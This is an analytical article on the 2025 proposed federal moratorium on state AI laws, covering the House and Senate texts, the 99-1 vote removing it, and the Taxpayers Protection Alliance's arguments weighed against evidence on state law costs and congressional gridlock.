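# The Taxpayers Protection Alliance and the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

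## The proposed moratorium and the Senate vote that removed it

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a clause to a large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The clause, which became known as the AI moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Congress had passed a statute on sexually explicit deepfakes but no general AI law, and the states were moving faster. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 AI bills were introduced nationwide in the first five months of the year, the vast majority in the states. Lawmakers rewrote the moratorium several times in the seven weeks after it was introduced. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

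The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (TPA), an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., was one of the groups that wanted the moratorium. It was founded in 2011 and is led by its president, David Williams. (The British TaxPayers' Alliance is a separate group.) TPA mostly works on federal spending and taxes. It has published reports on public subsidies for football stadiums and criticized the Postal Service for running in debt. It has also long opposed municipal broadband (internet networks that cities build or pay for), and in 2017 it ran a social media campaign against one planned for Louisville, Kentucky. Its free-market views have sometimes put it at odds with Republican presidents. Williams wrote to the White House against President Trump's tariffs in 2018, and in July 2025 TPA supported a court challenge to Trump's newer tariffs.

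The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where the two conflict. Congress can also specify which state laws it is overriding, which lawyers call express preemption. The moratorium included no federal AI rules to replace the state ones.

The moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget bill, probably because that required fewer votes. Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation, a procedure for bills that change spending, revenue or the debt limit, needs only a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have no effect on the budget, or whose effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, gives an opinion on each doubtful provision,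 and keeping one that breaks the rule takes 60 votes.

### The House text

The committee draft of May 11, as quoted in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on May 22, by 215 votes to 214, with longer wording. Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" those technologies where they had "entered into interstate commerce".

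The moratorium would have barred states and their cities and counties from enforcing state AI laws for ten years. States could still have passed new AI laws and kept existing ones.

The moratorium's reach depended a good deal on the third item in the list, automated decision systems. The bill's definition covered programs built on AI or machine learning, but also ones that used only statistical models or data analytics, as long as they reduced their results to a simple output, such as a score, category or recommendation, that served to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Plenty of software that isn't AI in the everyday sense would fit that description, including programs that produce insurers' risk ratings and the rent-setting programs that San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had banned landlords from using.

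Then came the exceptions. A state could go on enforcing a law that met these conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so as to help its adoption;
- it placed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability, tax and so on) unless federal law imposed that requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions;
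- it charged no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

The bill joins these conditions with "and," so on a literal reading a state law must meet all of them to qualify for the exception. An ordinary consumer fraud statute meets the second condition because it treats AI like everything else, but it fails the first because nobody wrote it to speed the adoption of AI. Frazier and Thierer, who favored the moratorium, presented the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which would be enough. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, likewise told a House hearing that states would stay free to use fraud laws that do not target AI, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The drafters may well have intended that result, and a court could also have reached it by holding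 that a general fraud statute does not "regulate" AI, but the exception as written did not guarantee it.

A separate exception let states enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it shortly before passage. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the change followed talks with consumer protection groups and that it mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that a state could still prosecute someone for spreading a sexual deepfake, but a law that let the victim sue would probably be unenforceable. Montana's law allowing candidates to sue over election deepfakes would have been unenforceable too.

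### Tying the pause to broadband money

The House version was vulnerable under the Byrd rule as soon as it reached the Senate. Its supporters could point to the $500 million that the same section gave the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems, and they argued that a single national market for AI would raise tax revenue. Opponents answered that the ban's only purpose was to limit state power and that any effect on the budget was a by-product. Several senators doubted the ban would survive, according to the law firm Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium*.

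Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His June 5 text dropped the direct prohibition, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The text instead offered $500 million for AI infrastructure, through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), only to states that paused their AI rules. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to make broadband grants to 56 states and territories. Grant terms are part of how the government spends money, so the measure now had a much better claim to belong in a budget bill. The parliamentarian approved the design on June 22. By then the drafters had also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", as Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) noted, but kept its ten-year length.

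What a state stood to lose was now in dispute. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and the government had committed that money to the states before Cruz wrote a word. His committee insisted that the pause would bind a state "if-and only if" it chose to take some of the new $500 million, in a statement that Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* quoted. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, called this wrong and went through the mechanism using Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI:

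1. Utah had been awarded the money but had not yet passed it on to the companies that would lay the cable.
2. The new text blocked spending "under this section", and the section in question was the entire BEAD statute, old money included.
3. Utah would therefore have to certify that it was not enforcing its AI law before it could pay anyone.
4. If it refused, the Commerce Department could cancel the award and offer the money again with the AI condition attached.

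Cantwell opposed the moratorium and had strong reason to read its text in the worst light, but lawyers working on a narrower question shared her reading. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) listed the effect on existing BEAD funding as a defect that the drafters still needed to fix. On June 30 they noted that the latest version still had the problem.

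### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Cruz also risked losing a vote on the provision. Any senator could move to strike it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had said he would. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted for the motion, it would need only four Republicans to pass. According to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, four had openly opposed the measure from the start. One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Without her, the motion would have had only 50 votes, and an amendment fails on a tie.

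Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which gives people rights over their own voices, including simulated ones. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a new text, *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, which her office released. It cut the moratorium to five years. It also changed the exceptions so that a law no longer had to promote AI to qualify as generally applicable, and it gave examples of laws that could qualify: those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, along with the common law.

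The same sentence then added a test, exempting such a law only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" and did so to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated the new examples as simple clarifications of an exemption that already covered general laws. (R Street, a free-market think tank, is Thierer's employer.) Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, came to nearly the opposite view. They argued that the ELVIS Act's burden on AI is disproportionate more or less by design, because the act bears almost entirely on AI companies. They thought the test applied to the whole list, not just its last item, the common law, because a comma separates the test from the list and because the common law is so general that it is the least likely to single out AI. On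 their reading, the deal probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn had bargained for.

Arnold and Bullock's reading of the text is the stronger one, and even a weaker reading would have caused trouble. They also expected that companies could sue under the moratorium to block enforcement, so Tennessee would have had to defend its statute in court before it could count on using it. The compromise also lacked the House version's exception for criminal penalties, so a criminal law aimed at AI deepfakes would have had to pass the same burden test as everything else.

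The compromise clearly required states that took a share of the new $500 million in broadband money to stop enforcing their AI laws, but the penalty was less clear. If one of those states broke the pause, the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase that does not limit the loss to the new money.

### The vote

The deal ended in less than a day, when Blackburn announced on the evening of Monday, June 30, that she could no longer support it. In a statement to MeriTalk, published in *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and online privacy. On the Senate floor, she listed AI and privacy bills that Congress had failed to pass and said that the states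 had done the work instead. Other Republicans had related worries about their states' existing laws and the broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Governors and attorneys general from both parties had been making the same argument for weeks.

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already introduced an amendment that day to strike the whole provision. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Blackburn then took the lead on an identical amendment, with Cantwell, Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins as co-sponsors. According to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), Cruz withdrew the compromise, amendment 2602, and the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment 2814 by 99 votes to 1. The *Digest* lists the vote under June 30 because the session ran through the night,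 but senators voted at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1. The amendment removed the entire section, including both the pause and the $500 million.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. Cruz voted to delete his own measure, though he still supported it. He told the Senate that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", and that "outside interests" had killed it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes his reason for giving way, which was that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Without Blackburn he would probably have lost anyway, and holding out would have forced fellow Republicans to go on record against their own governors.

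The 99 to 1 vote is therefore a poor measure of what senators thought of preemption. The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium included its author, and presumably others who would have voted for the five-year version a day earlier. The vote does show that hardly any senators were willing to defend the moratorium publicly once it was lost.

The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that morning by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The House could have restored the moratorium, but some House Republicans had turned against it by then. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among those who said they would not support a final bill that contained it. Trump signed the act without the moratorium on July 4.

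## Why TPA supported the moratorium

Juan Londoño, TPA's chief regulatory analyst, made the group's main argument for the moratorium in an American Spectator op-ed, *Don't Let California Write America's AI Laws*, on July 15, 2025, two weeks after the Senate removed the measure. Three days later, *In Support of the AI Moratorium and Sports Betting Misinformation* (Williams, 2025) repeated most of his argument in TPA's weekly newsletter, including the line that Congress "can and must pass the regulatory moratorium into law".

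Londoño mostly left the economic case to groups that had already made it in June. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told Senate leaders that a quarter of small business owners were avoiding AI tools because of legal worries. U.S. Black Chambers (2025) and six other small-business groups cited an estimate that California's proposed rules on automated decisions would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year, though the estimate was for a draft that California later softened. Londoño thought the most important argument, which none of the June letters made, was that the moratorium was "a strategic win for Congress" because it would make a national AI law easier to negotiate.

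TPA had set out its general view of AI regulation in March, two months before House Republicans proposed the moratorium. Williams, Savickas and colleagues wrote *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance* in response to a government request for ideas about a planned AI Action Plan. They wanted "light touch" rules against fraud and other familiar harms. They argued that regulators should first try to apply existing law to what AI systems produce, and should not write general rules for the technology, which they compared to regulating every product that contains steel. They also warned that the leading AI companies were lobbying for regulation because those companies could afford to comply and their smaller rivals could not.

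They conceded that states are usually good places to try out policies, but thought this worked badly online. A provider may be in one state, its servers in another and its customers anywhere, and a customer using a virtual private network will seem to be somewhere else, so the company can't easily tell which state's rules apply. They cited studies that put the cost of differing state data privacy laws at up to $112 billion a year. They did not ask for a moratorium on state AI laws, but they regretted that states were repeating the privacy experience with AI.

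### The regulatory floor and the blank canvas

Londoño started from the Constitution, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. He wrote that the moratorium's defenders had "correctly identified" AI regulation as a matter of interstate commerce. Most AI services are sold across state lines, so this part of his argument is probably the hardest to dispute. It shows that Congress may write national AI rules, but he still had to explain why Congress should block state rules before doing so.

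Londoño based his explanation on earlier fights in Congress over privacy and telecommunications. He argued that a group that wants strict rules goes to a friendly state legislature and gets most of what it wants. The resulting law becomes a "regulatory floor", and the group has little reason to accept anything weaker from Congress, which makes a compromise "practically impossible".

Suppose, for example, that campaigners want five protections and Congress would settle on three. If no state has acted, the campaigners accept three, which is better than none. If California has already granted four, a federal law that grants three and overrides California's would take one away, so they hold out. California's law protects only Californians, so the campaigners should weigh that loss against the gain in the other 49 states. But Londoño also argued that a single state can set "a de facto national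 standard". If companies follow California's rules everywhere, the campaigners already have four protections nationwide, and the federal law would leave them with three.

The floor argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about a de facto standard. That claim is in tension with TPA's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a company that follows one state's rules everywhere has only one set of rules to follow. Different laws could cause the two problems, but Londoño did not say which laws cause which problem.

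He thought the problem would get worse with time. Congress needs years to write a good national framework because AI has many uses, each with tradeoffs. Meanwhile, supporters of state laws complain that Congress is taking "too long" and pass more state laws. Congress can then either rush out a law that may prove "a massive blunder" or wait until the states have made a national law unattainable.

TPA expected the moratorium to give Congress a "blank canvas". With most state AI laws on hold, no side would enter negotiations with a favorable state law already in force, so each would have more reason to compromise. State laws could still have influenced the negotiations, however, because states could have resumed enforcing them when the pause ended.

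This helps explain why Londoño wanted the pause to last several years. A pause of only a year or two, he wrote, would either have little effect or force Congress into a "potentially industry-crushing law". A group that liked its state's law could wait for a short pause to end. He also wanted time for the technology to mature and for people to get past the hype about both its benefits and its risks. He didn't give a number, but by his reasoning the five years in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise would probably have been enough. He didn't discuss the reverse problem, that companies happy with no AI rules would have had little reason to bargain during the pause.

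Finally, Londoño addressed the objection, likely to come from conservatives in particular, that states should be free to try different policies. He agreed that they ordinarily should, but made an exception for "truly borderless technologies such as the internet and AI", where he argued that one state's restrictions "stifle" the approaches of others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had described how this could happen. If companies build one national product that satisfies the strictest states, customers in a state with no AI rules get the restricted product too.

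In the same newsletter, Williams defended legal sports betting, praising the move from offshore websites to "transparent, state-regulated platforms". Online betting crosses state lines as easily as a chatbot does, so some digital services evidently can operate under different rules in different states. Londoño's exception is more convincing for laws about how developers build a model than for laws about how a business uses AI on customers in a particular state, because developers usually build one model for the whole country.

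### Pennsylvania's deepfake law

The Spectator op-ed names no state laws and mentions California only in the headline. Londoño gave an example in another op-ed that July, Blaze Media's *AI faces death by a thousand state regulations*. He was responding to Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had called AI "very dangerous" and promised to regulate it. Londoño argued that state laws do damage even when they agree with federal law, because companies have to comply with both.

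His example was Pennsylvania's SB 1213, which he said outlaws using AI to produce sexual images of people without their consent. He wrote that Congress had already dealt with such images in the Take It Down Act, so companies now had to "navigate two separate statutes covering the same issue". He called this patchwork "a regulatory nightmare" for small startups.

Governor Josh Shapiro approved the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 125* (2024) nearly seven months before President Trump signed the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Pennsylvania was responding to a case in Lancaster County, where police were investigating fake nude photos that used the faces of more than 20 teenage girls. According to the Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Legislation to Combat AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors in PA*, the district attorney said that prosecutors could not bring charges in some cases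 because the images did not involve actual children.

The two laws overlap, but they are not copies of each other:

| | Pennsylvania's Act 125 | Federal Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | October 29, 2024 | May 19, 2025 |
| Fake sexual images of adults | A crime to disseminate them with intent to harass, annoy or alarm | A crime to publish them online without consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm |
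| Fake sexual images of minors | The same offense, with a higher grade; also a crime to distribute, possess or intentionally view AI-made child sexual abuse material | A crime to publish them online to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or for sexual gratification; other federal laws cover child pornography |
| Threats to publish | No new offense | A crime |
| Removal by companies | Rewords an older duty on internet providers to remove child sexual abuse material within five business days of official notice | Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |

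Londoño's description of the Pennsylvania law was also slightly inaccurate. Its new offense for fake images of adults punishes people for spreading them, but not for only making them. The federal offense is narrower in one respect, because it covers only material published through an online service. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) noted that courts might not count an image sent to one person by direct message as published. Pennsylvania requires only that someone "disseminates" the image, so its law may well cover cases that the federal one does not.

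The burden on AI startups also looks small. Pennsylvania's new offenses mainly target people who distribute the images. Developers who learn of AI-made child sexual abuse material are exempt from the child abuse offenses if they promptly report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, in line with existing federal reporting rules. Most of the new work for companies comes from the federal law, which gave platforms until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process. Companies can obey both laws, and Congress wrote that the federal offenses do not limit "any other relevant law".

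A California law would have given Londoño a better example. It requires social media platforms to let people report sexually explicit deepfakes and to remove those that meet the law's criteria, and Cantwell listed it among the laws the moratorium would block. The federal Take It Down Act requires much the same of platforms, so the same companies face both statutes, and any difference in deadlines or criteria would add to their compliance costs.

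The House moratorium would not have removed the duplication in Pennsylvania. It had an exception for criminal penalties, and Act 125's offenses are crimes, so Pennsylvania could have kept prosecuting them. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise lacked that exception, so the act would have had to pass the burden test. Its provisions on child sexual abuse material would probably have had the best chance of passing.

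The history of these laws also suggests that Londoño's point about the regulatory floor is too broad. According to the Congressional Research Service, states had been passing laws against nonconsensual intimate images for about 12 years before Congress passed the Take It Down Act. This does not refute him, because the federal offenses left the state laws in place, so supporters of those laws had nothing to give up. State laws may make it hard for Congress to pass the kind of law TPA wants, which would override them, but they do not necessarily prevent Congress from passing a law that adds to them.

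### TPA's statements before and after the vote

TPA's first public response to the Senate's action, *Taxpayer Watchdog Criticizes Senate Passage of One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), did not discuss AI or mention the moratorium, which senators had removed only hours before its release on July 1. In it, Williams criticized the budget bill as a whole. He objected to a national debt of more than $37 trillion, the Senate's rejection of a proposal to cut Medicaid spending, and new taxes on remittances and on solar and wind projects. He welcomed the extension of the 2017 tax cuts but called the bill "a gigantic missed opportunity".

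By July 15, Londoño was arguing that removing the moratorium from the budget bill "could actually prove helpful", because Congress could now pass "a more straightforward and cleaner bill" without the constraints of reconciliation. A separate bill could indeed be simpler, since it would not need the disputed condition on broadband grants. But Londoño did not mention that it would normally have to overcome a filibuster, which would require seven votes from the Democratic side even if every Republican senator supported the bill.

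Three days later, Williams left that passage and the paragraph introducing the blank canvas out of the newsletter, perhaps to save space. He also listed two interviews from July 17, his own with a Baltimore television station about AI regulation and Londoño's on a St. Louis radio show about the moratorium.

TPA is not known to have signed any letter supporting the moratorium before the vote. Its name does not appear on the main supporters' letters of May and June 2025. Alliance for the Future (2025) was the only signer of its May 28 letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter of June 9 had more than 100 signers, nearly all of them business associations. The small-business letter of June 27, which the U.S. Black Chambers published, had seven. Williams signed a later coalition letter to members of Congress, which Independent Women (2026) published in January 2026.

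TPA's publications from those weeks were mostly about other things. *Credit Card Regulations and Over the Counter Opportunities* (Williams, 2025), the June 6 newsletter, did not mention AI. TPA's blog posts from April 25 to May 19 had titles about taxes, health care and bank deposit insurance, and its posts from June 2 to June 13 were about housing, trade and taxes, among other subjects. Dan Savickas, TPA's vice president of policy, discussed the budget bill on a Cincinnati radio station on June 4 and may have brought up the moratorium.

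Americans for Tax Reform, another free-market advocacy group, urged the Senate in June to support the moratorium. Its president, Grover Norquist, argued that AI "spans state lines" and that the federal government should regulate it. TPA had made much the same case against state AI laws in March, but its earliest known endorsement of the moratorium is from July, after the Senate had voted.

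## The case against the moratorium and the points in dispute

Opponents mainly objected that the moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones. Seventeen Republican governors (2025) raised this objection with their party's leaders in Congress on June 27. They praised the rest of the budget bill and endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but they wanted the moratorium taken out. They cited Utah's disclosure law and Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people. Under the moratorium, the governors wrote, such laws would have to wait ten years for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress". In July, TPA welcomed the same lack of federal rules as a "blank canvas".

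On June 3, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) had signed a letter objecting to the moratorium. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped organize the letter, quoted it in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The lawmakers cited "the long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms" and saw no reason to expect better on AI. They also warned that the moratorium would affect much more than AI developers. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) reproduced their list of laws at risk, which included rules on government technology purchases and protections for patients.

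*AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) reports that 40 state attorneys general also asked Congress not to block state AI laws; Senator Blackburn put the number at 37. The Markup found that opponents outside government included the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, which are rarely on the same side.

A week after the vote, Blackburn (2025) repeated in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* that Congress should pass its own laws before blocking the states'. She and TPA both wanted a federal law that displaced state rules, but TPA wanted the pause to come first. She also thought that state laws would help Congress write a good federal law, because it could watch several approaches and choose the best. The American Civil Liberties Union made the same point from the left in Venzke's (2025) letter to senators.

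Conservative child-safety advocates also objected to the moratorium. Tutor (2025), in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, noted that 38 states had updated their laws on child sexual abuse material to cover AI-generated images. The other 12 could not have followed if they took the broadband money. Tutor, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, also used the supporters' argument about California against the moratorium. California, with a budget of $325 billion, could afford to refuse the money and keep regulating, while a small Republican state with a budget of $4 billion could not. The moratorium might then have stopped moderate states from regulating but not California, the state that TPA worried about most.

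That is a serious problem for the Senate version, but it doesn't apply to the House text, which would have bound California directly, or to the separate bill that Londoño called for in July.

### What differing state laws cost

Most state AI bills never become law, though supporters of the moratorium often cited the number of bills in state legislatures. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. It found that 67 of the 144 laws dealt with deepfakes, 22 put duties only on public agencies and 27 contained no mandates. Only 28 placed specific mandates on private companies that build or use AI.

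Most of those mandates were narrow. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (November 2025) described each one. Nebraska barred health insurers' reviewers from denying care based solely on an algorithm's output, and California required food delivery platforms to give customers a way to reach a person. The broader total included a Utah statute that mainly confirms that fraud committed with AI counts as fraud.

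Other researchers got different totals because they counted different things:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | All AI-related state laws, broadly defined, 2025 | 144 |
| Brennen, New York University | State AI laws, 2025 | 159 |
| Gluck and colleagues, Future of Privacy Forum | Bills aimed at industry, 2025 | 210 introduced, 11 signed by autumn |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Laws that affect private AI developers and users, 2023–2025 | 27, in 14 states |

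The autumn figure comes from *The State of State AI*, which Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) finished before the governors of California and New York had acted on several major bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) includes the ones that became law. By any of the narrower counts, an AI company faced at most a few dozen state laws at the end of 2025, and few companies would have been subject to all of them.

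A few dozen laws could still be expensive to obey. But to show that the patchwork was the problem, TPA would need to estimate how much more it costs to obey different state laws than one national law. Most of the published figures measure something else or are not measurements.

The best-known estimate concerns Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group focused on the state's economy, projected that the act would reduce employment by about 40,000 jobs and output by nearly $7 billion in 2030. It assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries and ran that assumption through an economic model. The 1 percent was an illustration of what "even a minimal cost burden" could do, rather than an observed increase.

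The institute's estimate for developers is even less reliable. It uses a finding that the amount raised in an average European venture capital deal fell by about 40 percent after the European Union's privacy law took effect. The institute estimated a loss of 764 jobs when it applied that drop to venture capital in Colorado, and 30,359 when it applied it to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth. The larger estimate depends on treating a drop in the size of startup investments as a drop in the growth of the entire industry.

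Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, then scaled the Colorado analysis up to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs. They said the institute had projected a 1 percent fall in productivity, but that figure appears to have been an assumption in the original analysis, not a result. They also reported a survey in which 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. The survey is good evidence that small businesses are worried, but respondents were not reporting what they had spent.

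California's cost forecast for its rules on automated decisions has more detail behind it. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, traced the source of the per-business figure that small-business groups had quoted to the Senate. The state's economists assumed 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time at $91.14 an hour, and based the hours partly on their own understanding of the rules. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, suspects that the official numbers are too low, but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". The figure covers only one state's rule, and a federal law with the same requirements would cost a company about as much.

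The privacy figure that TPA used in March is meant to isolate the cost of a patchwork. It matches the top of a range, $98 billion to $112 billion a year, that MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche* reported from a model by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors preemption. But ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) projected costs for a future in which all 50 states had their own privacy laws, rather than measuring costs already incurred. Twenty states had such laws by January 2026, according to Crenshaw (2026), and most had copied Virginia's. In a later ITIF report, Johnson (2026) found that the state laws agree on more significant points than they differ on.

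TPA's complaint fits the chatbot laws of 2026 much better. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 14 of them by July 1. Most follow the laws California and New York passed in 2025 in requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and safeguards around self-harm, but they differ in ways that matter to a small company. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Oregon lets individuals sue, Georgia's law covers chatbots built into other products, and Tennessee has made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. Engine lobbies for startups and may be reading these laws at their harshest, but a firm with a chatbot and customers in all three states would need a lawyer.

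The evidence on cost for 2025 moderately favors the moratorium's opponents. State AI laws did impose a burden, but it was much smaller than the number of bills suggested, and the large dollar figures came from assumptions. Unmeasured costs could still be large, however, and TPA's case has become stronger as chatbot laws have spread.

### Whether a pause would have helped Congress

Londoño drew on the history of privacy law to argue that strict state laws make a federal compromise nearly impossible. The failure of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have overridden most state privacy laws, closely fits this argument. A House committee approved the bill in July 2022 by 53 votes to 2, with both opponents being California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, then objected that the bill did not guarantee the protections Californians already had, and the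 House never voted on it.

The bill faced other obstacles besides California. Senator Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee at the time, thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2024 she helped write a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, which also failed. Its sponsors lost the support of civil rights groups by dropping protections against discrimination, and the House committee canceled its vote in June after Republican leaders objected. The absence of state laws would not have settled either dispute.

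The years before California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018 are a better test, because Congress then had something like the blank canvas TPA wanted. Kolas (2023), in *A Federalism Opportunity in a Congressional Failure*, a brief for the free-market Buckeye Institute, cites a January 2021 Brookings Institution article that already referred to "20 years of debate" over a federal law. By that count, Congress had about 17 years in which no state had a comprehensive law to defend, and it didn't pass a federal one. ITIF's *Maintaining a Light-Touch Approach to Data Protection in the United States* (2022) blamed the federal stalemate on partisan debates and "an unwillingness to compromise", and described the states as acting while it lasted. That nearly reverses Londoño's account of cause and effect, even though ITIF shares TPA's goal.

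AI legislation has a shorter history, but it looks similar. The Common Sense Institute counted more than 150 AI bills in Congress from January 2023 to January 2025, none of which passed. Colorado was the only state to enact a broad AI law in that time, and that law had not taken effect.

Supporters of the pause can reply that Congress faced no deadline before 2018, whereas a moratorium would have had an end date, and Congress sometimes acts when something is about to expire. An end date might have prompted Congress to act near the end of a five-year pause, but it seems less likely to have done so in the first year of a ten-year one.

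State laws also give businesses a reason to want a federal law. Crenshaw's case for federal privacy legislation in 2026 rests on the cost of the state laws, especially the stricter ones in California and Maryland. If Congress had blocked those laws in advance, the Chamber would have had less reason to press for a federal replacement.

The record therefore supports the opponents fairly strongly on whether a pause would have led to a federal law, but it supports TPA on the narrower point that members of Congress will defend a state law their constituents already have. The opponents' case is also limited, because pressure from the states has not yet produced a federal law either. A June 2026 commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) still described Congress as "gridlocked" on AI.

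### What general laws already cover

Critics charged that the moratorium would leave people unprotected, and supporters replied that general laws would still apply. Alliance for the Future told the Senate that "existing, technology-neutral protections" would remain enforceable. The House text did not clearly guarantee this, though better drafting could have. It is harder to determine how much those laws would have covered.

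Existing laws cover fraud well, which Utah's statute more or less reflects. They also cover much discrimination. An employer who unlawfully rejects applicants because of their race is liable whether a manager or a program made the choice. When Colorado rewrote its AI Act in 2026, it divided liability between developers and users of AI "under existing anti-discrimination law", according to the law firm FKKS (2026). But a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. General discrimination law usually doesn't require notice, an explanation or an appeal, which help people use the rights they have.

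The clearest gap in older statutes is for AI-generated sexual images of children, as the Lancaster County case showed. Changes to the law in 38 states suggest that lawmakers in both parties doubted those statutes were adequate. The Take It Down Act has since filled part of the gap.

Some state laws impose duties before anyone is hurt. California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. Under general law, a family could perhaps sue after a death, but no regulator could require the protocol beforehand. Nor could a regulator use general law to make developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes, as some state laws do. TPA would probably answer that such duties are premature for a young technology. That is a reasonable position, but it means leaving some harms to be dealt with afterward,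 because general law doesn't impose the same duties.

The opponents have much stronger evidence on child sexual abuse material and on preventive duties. TPA has the stronger case on fraud, and discrimination falls somewhere in between.

### Whether one state sets the national rule

Londoño's claim that a single state can set "a de facto national standard" has held up best for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these models' risks. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using the models internally.

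New York's legislature had written its own version, the RAISE Act. The governor agreed to sign it with changes that brought it close to California's law, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the legislature has since enacted them. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which keeps the same core and adds independent audits from 2028. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the bill had nearly unanimous support in the legislature. IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it covers, also backed it. Engine reports that OpenAI described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard and the rest of the market follows, which is much the same thing Londoño had warned about.

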